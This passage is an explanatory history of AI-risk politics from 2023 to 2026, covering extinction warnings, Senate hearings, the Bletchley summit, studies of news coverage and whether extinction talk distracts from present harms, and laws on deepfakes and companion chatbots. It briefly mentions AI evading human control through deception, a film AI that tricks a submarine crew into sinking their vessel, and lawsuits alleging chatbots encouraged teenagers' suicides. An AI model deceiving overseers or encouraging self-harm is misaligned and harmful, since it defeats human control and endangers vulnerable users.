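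In Geneva, a few governments, including those developing autonomous weapons, can block rules on the weapons by withholding consent, as a few European governments had done to keep out new genetically modified crops. A frightening film may have helped persuade the majority to support the rules, but it gave Russia no reason to consent.

### An open letter, a hearing and 22 words

ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, let people try a powerful AI system. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. The signers asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. They also wanted a dedicated regulator,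 independent audits and legal liability for harm. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Musk had registered his own AI company that March. But the letter put the idea of stopping AI development into the news, where politicians had to respond to it.

Officials did not take fear of AI very seriously at first. On 30 March 2023, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Three and a half years later, Fortune (2026) reported that senators from both parties had responded to a similar viral warning within about 48 hours.

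That spring, the message spread on YouTube through "The AI Dilemma", a talk by Tristan Harris. Harris, a former Google employee, had become famous through *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the harm done by social media. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*, a hostile account, traces his path from the film to the talk to an invitation to a Senate meeting on AI with Musk and Bill Gates.

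The talk included the statistic that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The figure came from a 2022 survey whose organisers contacted more than 4,000 people, of whom 162 answered that question. The question also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power. Neither qualification appeared on screen. The 1988 framework would predict this, since a station shortens a message and keeps the dramatic part.

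On 16 May 2023 Altman, by then head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, a more familiar danger. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear.

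Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers listed in Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the company heads Altman and Demis Hassabis, a Californian congressman and a former president of Estonia. The statement was 22 words long and proposed no remedy, which is probably why people who disagreed about remedies, or who ran rival companies, could all sign it. In Kingdon's terms, it drew a great deal of attention to the problem but did not advance any policy.

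The signers did not speak for the whole profession. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most. Most did not name extinction. But the question measured which concerns were foremost in their minds, and a researcher can think extinction quite possible and still worry more about something she sees every week.

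In July the same subcommittee heard from Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published an outline for a law that would create a licensing body much like the one Altman had suggested, but Congress did not enact it. That same month, Senate leaders held the closed meeting that Harris attended.

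### Bletchley Park and the executive order

The British government acted sooner. On 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would hold an international summit on AI safety. The summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contained no binding rules.

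The summit's longer-lasting results were two institutes and a report. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced its own. Several companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, though no law required it. Governments also asked Bengio to lead an international review of the scientific evidence. Later summits paid much less attention to catastrophe, and in 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. But the British institute still tests models, much as Downs would have predicted.

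President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, two days before the summit. Its subjects included discrimination, privacy, jobs and the labelling of AI-generated content. The part most relevant to catastrophe required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing power. The order's list of capabilities that made a model dangerous included the ability to evade human control through deception.

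Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is an AI called the Entity, which escapes human control and tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

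The episode resembles Reagan's response to *WarGames*, but the evidence of influence is weaker because Biden's staff were already working on AI policy. The White House had called in the heads of the leading AI companies on 4 May. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened in America, it announced voluntary safety promises by seven companies and said that an order was coming. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and had heard how software can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. The film may have added to the president's interest, but he would very probably have issued the order without it.

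Biden could act quickly on fear of AI because he did not need a new law. For the reporting duty he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, as the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its pesticide statute to ban EDB. But his successor could also revoke the order without Congress, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. The Republicans had promised the revocation in their 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites the revocation as a sign of how political the subject had become.

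### What the news and its readers worried about

News coverage of AI grew sharply after ChatGPT's release and also became darker. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, covering the six months before the release and the six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software to label the kind of situation each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a crime. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. That works out to an increase from about 50 such articles a month to about 377, mostly because overall coverage grew.

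The tone of individual sentences changed more. Language about warnings became three times as common. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other did so in 31 and 67.5 per cent. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger-related sentences about vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to nearly a third.

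Extinction took up a small part of the coverage of AI's harms and risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used an AI model to sort 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported harms or risks of AI between January 2022 and October 2024, and an article could fall under several headings.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
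| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The model put about 15 per cent of a test sample under a plainly wrong heading, so the smaller figures are uncertain. Even so, they don't fit the complaint in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a critique of AI alarm, that existential risk "gets most of the attention". The complaint may have been truer of open letters and summits than of ordinary news.

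In the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning ones. In their separate study of American news, Allaham and colleagues found that when outlets wrote about failures of AI systems, right-leaning ones concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones concentrated on unreliable products. Right-leaning outlets also wrote a great deal about governments making AI "woke". Republican hostility to Biden's order may therefore have come from hearing that the people writing the rules were part of the danger, rather than from hearing less about catastrophe.

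The conversation on Twitter seems to have moved away from the pattern of 2014, as people who could use ChatGPT had more ordinary complaints. In *ChatGPT in the public eye*, Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues (2024) analysed 368,359 tweets from the chatbot's first period of use and described a shift from theoretical concerns to practical ones.

*How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) compared South Korean news coverage of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, with readers' comments. Kim and Jung collected 56,468 articles from January 2023 to June 2024 on the country's largest news portal, along with 68,393 comments, taking up to ten of the most-liked under each article. They used software to group the texts by topic, then compared the topics with 22 risks from earlier research. To do this, they turned each text into a list of numbers and measured how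 similar the lists were. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation, and they treat 0.5 as the lowest meaningful score. The government column comes from an earlier analysis of official guidelines on using generative AI.

| Rank | Reader comments | News articles | Government guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misuse (0.51) | Cybersecurity (0.58) | Leaks of sensitive information |
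| 2 | Upheaval in industries (0.51) | Misuse (0.56) | False output |
| 3 | Governance (0.49) | Upheaval in industries (0.52) | Privacy |
| 4 | Jobs (0.48) | Governance (0.51) | Intellectual property |
| 5 | Leaks (0.48) | False output (0.51) | Bias |

News articles stressed cybersecurity, which is not among the readers' top five concerns, and jobs appear only in the readers' column. Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified certain risks but had limited influence on what the public discussed. The scores are close together, and only two in the readers' column reach the threshold, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. The topics are more informative. Many Koreans evidently encountered generative AI as an issue affecting their savings, since the biggest groups of articles were about business, robots and chipmakers, and the biggest group of comments was about short selling, or betting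 that a share price will fall.

The study could not measure how much Koreans feared extinction because its 22 risks did not include it. One commenter compared ChatGPT to *The Terminator* and predicted that machines would keep people as servants, but the software classified the comment under cryptocurrencies and damages.

### Did the companies promote the fear?

Some critics suspected a commercial motive behind the signatures on the extinction statement. The economist Bruce Yandle had described a similar alliance in 1983. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell without competition from shops. In June 2023 the technology investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI, casting sincere believers in catastrophe as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers. A $5 million safety audit would be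 a small expense for a firm that spends $1 billion on a model, but it could ruin one that spends $10 million. Licensing might also stop people from giving models away, which would remove the cheapest competition.

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research team, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with free models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators.

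OpenAI's conduct gave the critics some evidence. In June 2023, weeks after Altman called for AI licences in Washington, *Time* magazine reported that the company had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own should not automatically count as high-risk. A company may sincerely want strict rules for future machines and light ones for what it sells now, but that combination also costs it less.

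Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which he would have been unlikely to do if he were trying to help the company. Bengio and Russell worked at universities. Altman had told the Senate that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and free models, and the threshold in Biden's order put the reporting duty on the largest developers first. The critics had interests too. Meta was giving its models away, and Andreessen's firm invested in start-ups that a licensing system might burden.

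Most of the money for the campaign came from outside the AI industry. Weiss-Blatt, a persistent critic of AI alarm, reports that the Future of Life Institute gave Harris's organisation $500,000 for work on AI policy and for coordinating messages about existential risk. The institute is a charity that got most of its money from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. It has some ties to industry, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 and Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, was an early investor in Anthropic. But the campaign looks more like the work of wealthy believers than corporate marketing.

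The order of events also counts against the larger version of the charge. The fear spread in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and helped lead to its founding. Altman wrote about the threat in early 2015, when he had no AI product to protect. It is much more plausible that companies used an existing fear to argue for rules they could accept, and that their support lasted only while it suited them. In May 2025, under a president who opposed such rules, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Whether the danger is real is a separate question from who profits by talking about it, and so is whether talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does.

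## 2023 to 2025: whether talk of extinction displaces other AI harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the 22-word statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors' view that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editors also feared such talk would push countries into a race to build AI and let a small group of executives dominate the debate.

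Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender directed the same complaint at regulators in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed harms that AI systems were already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They argued that company laboratories misdirect regulators by publishing weak research about imaginary dangers. Part of their case was that language models cannot reason at all. Later models have made that claim hard to defend, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that the companies' warnings fitted a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech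 Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by four AI researchers and published in Noema, suggests how talk of extinction might distract from other AI harms. People and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on one danger. This resembles Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, except that the damage comes from the dangers everyone has stopped looking at.

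These arguments concern how legislatures use their time, as well as whether the public will stop caring about deepfakes. A legislature can hold only so many hearings in a year. If it devotes them to machines that do not exist yet, most of the witnesses will be people trying to build them, and the rules they propose will mostly bind future products. Wrongful arrests caused by face-recognition errors then get neither a hearing nor a law, even if every senator sympathises with the people arrested.

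### The replies

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, answered that *Nature*'s editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price used commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. The scientists who worry about extinction put the chance far above that, so he thought it close to reckless for *Nature* to call their warnings fearmongering.

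This answers the complaint that the danger is too speculative to discuss. It doesn't show that discussing it takes nothing away from other problems, and Price accepts that limited time and money force choices. Much of the disagreement about distraction is about how likely extinction is, because Price's rule gives very different results at different odds. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-100 chance of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, while a chance of one in ten million means 800. Anyone who accepts the first figure will think a Senate hearing on extinction is worth the time, but Hanna and Bender, who call the danger a fantasy, will think it deserves no time at all.

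Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers and one an employee of the Future of Life Institute, argue that the success of ChatGPT explains both the alarm about AI and the surge in investment, so neither need have caused the other. Investment in generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the figure for 2022. They also note that executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and that tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down risks. They concede some conflict between addressing immediate harms and preventing extinction. For instance, removing bias and abuse from training data may reduce immediate harms but do little to prevent a loss of control.

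Others deny that the two concerns conflict much. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 *Time* article, that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The *Noema* writers, who thought the extinction threat an illusion, also said that attention to present problems would help with long-term ones. If both are right, displacement would do less damage, because a rule written for one danger would give some protection against the other.

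None of this settles whether displacement has happened. Talk of extinction might change what individuals worry about, what journalists cover and donors fund, or what legislators spend their time on. There is more evidence about individuals than about journalists and donors, and the least about legislators.

### Five headlines and a questionnaire

The main test on individuals is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and preregistered their hypotheses for all three before collecting the data. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

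Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

In Study 1, participants then rated from 1 to 5 how far AI would cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, both from 1 to 10. They used all three ratings in Study 3.

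The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The last column is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as meaningful.

| What participants rated | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
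| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
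| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make immediate harms seem smaller, and in Study 1 they made AI seem more capable of causing those harms too. Participants thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include human extinction.

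The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sizeable sign of distraction. It misses the usual threshold for statistical significance by a thousandth, which is too little to justify ignoring it. Study 3 gives a better reason for doubt. Its published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. But the gap between the two studies is also wider than chance would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harms, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them. Either difference might matter, so it would be worth testing the result again, preferably in Britain.

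The title of Hoes and Gilardi's paper claims more than an experiment of this kind can establish. Each participant read five short items on one occasion. Someone whose ranked feed shows extinction videos for six months sees far more, and each video takes a slot that could have gone to another story about AI. In the experiment, stories did not compete for slots, and no outside event occurred, such as a fatal accident or a scandal, that might have shifted attention either way.

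The questionnaire reminded people of immediate harms by asking about them, whereas crowding out in politics happens mainly because nobody raises the subject. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how readily people think of these harms without a prompt.

Hoes put the finding more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. Some critics were already moving toward this view. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for attacking AI hype, responded to the article by admitting that he had been wrong to think long-term risks distract from present ones, and said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

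The experiments do not seem to have been independently replicated so far. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, counts them as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from other AI harms, but leaves open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

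### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have debated a similar question for much longer. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one fear grows, others must shrink. The recession that began in 2008 seemed to support this, since concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States as the economy got worse.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test, because a frightening new danger suddenly took over the news. In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point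 scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

Public discussion changed far more. Evensen and colleagues also searched almost 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. They suggest that people's attention may be limited even if their capacity for worry is not.

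When a danger gets less attention, people may soon worry about it less. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which people found an environmental risk more frightening and more worth tackling when their attention was directed to it, even for a moment, than when it was not. This also makes it more likely that asking about a risk in a questionnaire such as Hoes and Gilardi's partly restores the concern being measured.

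Support for new laws may be easier to displace than worry is. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes an experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans who read a message mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression supported climate policies less than people who read about climate alone. Other studies in the review had opposite results, including one which found that concern about climate change rose in several European countries during the pandemic.

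Worry can also spread from one danger to another, a process that *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalisation. This is probably more common when the dangers share a cause. COVID-19 and climate change have largely separate causes, but extinction and deepfakes are both dangers from AI, so a reader frightened by one may well become more suspicious of the whole technology. The climate research is therefore a better guide to attention than to how fears about AI affect one another. Concern about biased software may also be easier to dislodge because it is newer than concern about climate change, which was already settled for many people long before 2020.

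### News, searches and grants

Most news coverage of AI's harms was about harms other than extinction. In a study of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues found privacy problems in 13.6 per cent of articles on AI's harms and risks, and discrimination in 13.0 per cent, each nearly twice the share for existential risk. Even in Europe, one of the two regions that gave extinction the most coverage, its share was only 9 per cent. These figures are totals for almost three years, though, so they would barely change if extinction had crowded out every other harm for a few weeks in mid-2023.

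In a small Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 opinion articles about AI from leading newspapers, the last from October 2023. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, 11 as mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 as not about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased faster. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles.

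Two articles in the Gothenburg newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* suggest how talk of extinction and talk of other AI harms might even encourage each other. On 18 February 2023 the paper printed a warning that the leading AI companies were playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed a piece whose title says that scare stories about AI hide the real problems. One of Bruinsma's co-authors had co-written the second piece, so a colleague classified it for the study to avoid a conflict of interest. Critics who complain about extinction talk usually list the harms they would rather discuss, and a newspaper that has printed an alarming claim has a reason to print the reply.

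The broadest check of whether talk of extinction drew attention and money away from other AI harms dates from late 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on it. The person who did it worked in AI governance and was closer to the side worried about extinction, but admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. Google searches for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and copyright rose after extinction became news in the spring of 2023, though searches for autonomous weapons fell. Prominent critics of the industry gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before.

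A rising trend cannot rule out displacement, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in everything to do with AI. The check also estimated how other searches changed with searches for extinction risk when general interest in AI was held constant. When searches for extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. Most of the other estimates could not be distinguished from chance. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because a single lawsuit or television interview can prompt people to search. Searches for a campaigner's name are also a poor measure of concern about what she campaigns against.

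Grants are easier to interpret, and some of the groups that complained of distraction were getting more money. The table divides each grant from two large American foundations across the years it was meant to cover.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Foundation to the Algorithmic Justice League | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Ford Foundation to DAIR | $333,000 | $550,000 |
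| MacArthur Foundation to AI for the People | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement. In November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million over an unspecified period for work on AI's current harms. But the check listed no renewal of the two-year, $1 million grant that MacArthur gave DAIR in 2021. Foundations also take months to decide, so grants made in 2023 may reflect priorities from before the alarm. Nobody knows how much these groups would have received if extinction had never made the news.

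Far more money was available for work on extinction risk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the Future of Life Institute had received more than $600 million, about three times what the ten foundations promised together. That money could buy more lobbying, but it is weaker evidence that funding moved away from other AI harms, because the cryptocurrency donation behind most of it came two years before the alarm about extinction. A donor who gives a fortune to prevent extinction might otherwise have given nothing to a campaign against biased software.

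### Hearings, summits and committee reports

The Bletchley Park summit is the best example of governments crowding out discussion of other AI harms. Three of its four discussions of AI's risks dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those problems. That division of labour is reasonable if the others do the work, but it still left people with immediate concerns competing for one session.

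At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments turned their attention away from extinction. In *Are AI existential risks real, and what should we do about them?*, Brookings, a Washington research institute, called this "all to the good" for the time being, because resources were limited and other risks were more urgent. Brookings thus accepted that extinction and other AI risks compete for officials' time, but still urged officials to understand the longer-term threat.

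There is less sign that the two concerns compete in domestic policy. Biden's executive order dealt with both kinds of danger, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". She had warned that same month that prioritizing hypothetical harms would divert money and legislative attention. Narayanan cites the order as a case in which campaigners on extinction and on immediate harms helped each other despite their reluctance to cooperate. But a legislature has limited time, so it can't make room for everyone as an order can by getting longer.

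American state governments seem to have almost completely neglected catastrophic risks from AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one and compared the risks those reports mentioned with the risks in a large collection of academic papers.

| Risk | Share of academic papers | Share of state reports |
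|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| AI that performs worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

This is roughly what Wiener's account of neglected catastrophes would predict. The academic papers are a biased basis for comparison, because the collection contains only papers that set out to classify AI's risks. Many committees also had to advise on the state's own use of AI, where a biased benefits system is a more likely problem than a machine with its own goals. Enthusiasm for AI is more likely than talk of extinction to have crowded out immediate harms in these reports. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how deeply each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in different fields. Government services scored 30 out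 of a possible 36 for benefits and 21 for risks, and no report mentioned any risk in farming.

Hanna and Bender's complaint matters most in Congress, but nobody seems to have measured whether talk of extinction displaces other AI harms there. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closest. It studies six hearings on AI held in 2023 and 2024 by the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. To trace the industry's influence, it records who testified and which ideas about AI kept coming up, but not how long senators spent on each kind of risk. A single well-known exchange, such as Blumenthal's with Altman, is not enough to show how senators divided their attention over two years of hearings.

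The laws that states passed are limited evidence of displacement. States passed rules on deepfakes before they passed any on frontier AI, so complete displacement is implausible. But this doesn't show whether legislators would have passed more deepfake rules, or passed them sooner, if they had heard less about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to use committee calendars and transcripts to count the hours given to each danger before and after the spring of 2023. They would also need to separate AI's share of the calendar from how that share was divided among harms, because a scare that doubled the number of AI hearings could give extinction half of them without reducing the time spent on deepfakes.

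## 2024 to 2026: the AI harms that became law first

The first major AI laws to follow a public outcry dealt with sexual images and with chatbots that teenagers confide in. The US Congress, the California legislature and the European Union each passed one within fourteen months, all by wide margins.

| Harm | When the alarm spread | Law | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | October 2023 to January 2024 | US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Senate unanimous, House 409 to 2 |
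| Chatbots and teenage suicide | October 2024 to August 2025 | California's Senate Bill 243, October 2025 | Assembly 59 to 1, Senate 33 to 3 |
| "Nudification" tools | January 2026 | EU ban, July 2026 | Parliament 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions |

### Deepfakes in two schools

In October 2023, a boy at a high school in Aledo, Texas, copied ordinary photos of girls from social media, used an AI app to make them look naked, and spread the results on Snapchat. One of the girls was Elliston Berry, who was 14. The same month, girls at a school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys there had done the same to them. Far more people heard about the technique in January 2024, when someone posted sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift on X. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it.

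The schoolgirls probably did more than the singer to shape the law. Berry's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to delete the pictures and succeeded only after the office of Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, stepped in. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Berry and Francesca Mani, one of the Westfield girls, told their stories to reporters and politicians, and in March 2025 Melania Trump began promoting the bill. The story changed little as reporters, politicians and Trump repeated it, because it was short and already included a remedy, which was to make the company delete the picture.

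The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent if doing so causes harm or is meant to. Similar rules cover real intimate images and images of minors. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Sites and apps that mainly carry users' posts must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Digital Policy Alert's *Notice-and-removal obligations for platforms under the TAKE IT DOWN Act* says this duty began on 19 May 2026, a year after the president signed the law.

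The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish an image, but not to make one. A boy who makes a deepfake of a classmate and keeps it on his phone does not break this law, and neither does the company that sold him the app. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs "Take It Down Act" Into Law* (2025), the criminal penalties appear to target people who post images, not platforms. Victims also have to find the images themselves before they can ask for their removal.

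Free speech groups had a different complaint, that the Act encourages platforms to delete lawful pictures. It protects a platform that deletes one in good faith but sets no penalty of its own for a false request, so a cautious company has good reason to delete a picture before checking whether the request is valid. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was. These objections barely slowed the bill. The law firm ZwillGen notes that both the National Organization for Women and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children supported it, and few politicians wanted to explain a vote against it.

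### Two deaths and a law on companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and in August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

Lawsuits did much of the amplifying in these cases, although Kasperson and colleagues did not list them among their amplification stations in 1988. A legal complaint can quote private conversations that reporters could not otherwise have seen, and journalists can repeat the quotations on the day the parents file it. The allegations therefore reach the public long before a court has tested them. Legislators acted without waiting for an answer to the hard question of whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

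The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* describes how the Californian bill advanced. Early in 2025 Padilla held a press conference with Garcia, who later testified at several hearings. After learning of Raine's death in August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature. The two chambers passed the bill on 10 and 11 September, about two weeks after the Raines filed their lawsuit. Raine's death probably sped up the bill and made it harder to oppose, but the bill was already well advanced. The description "first in the nation" is debatable, because New York had put a shorter set of rules on companion chatbots into its budget that May.

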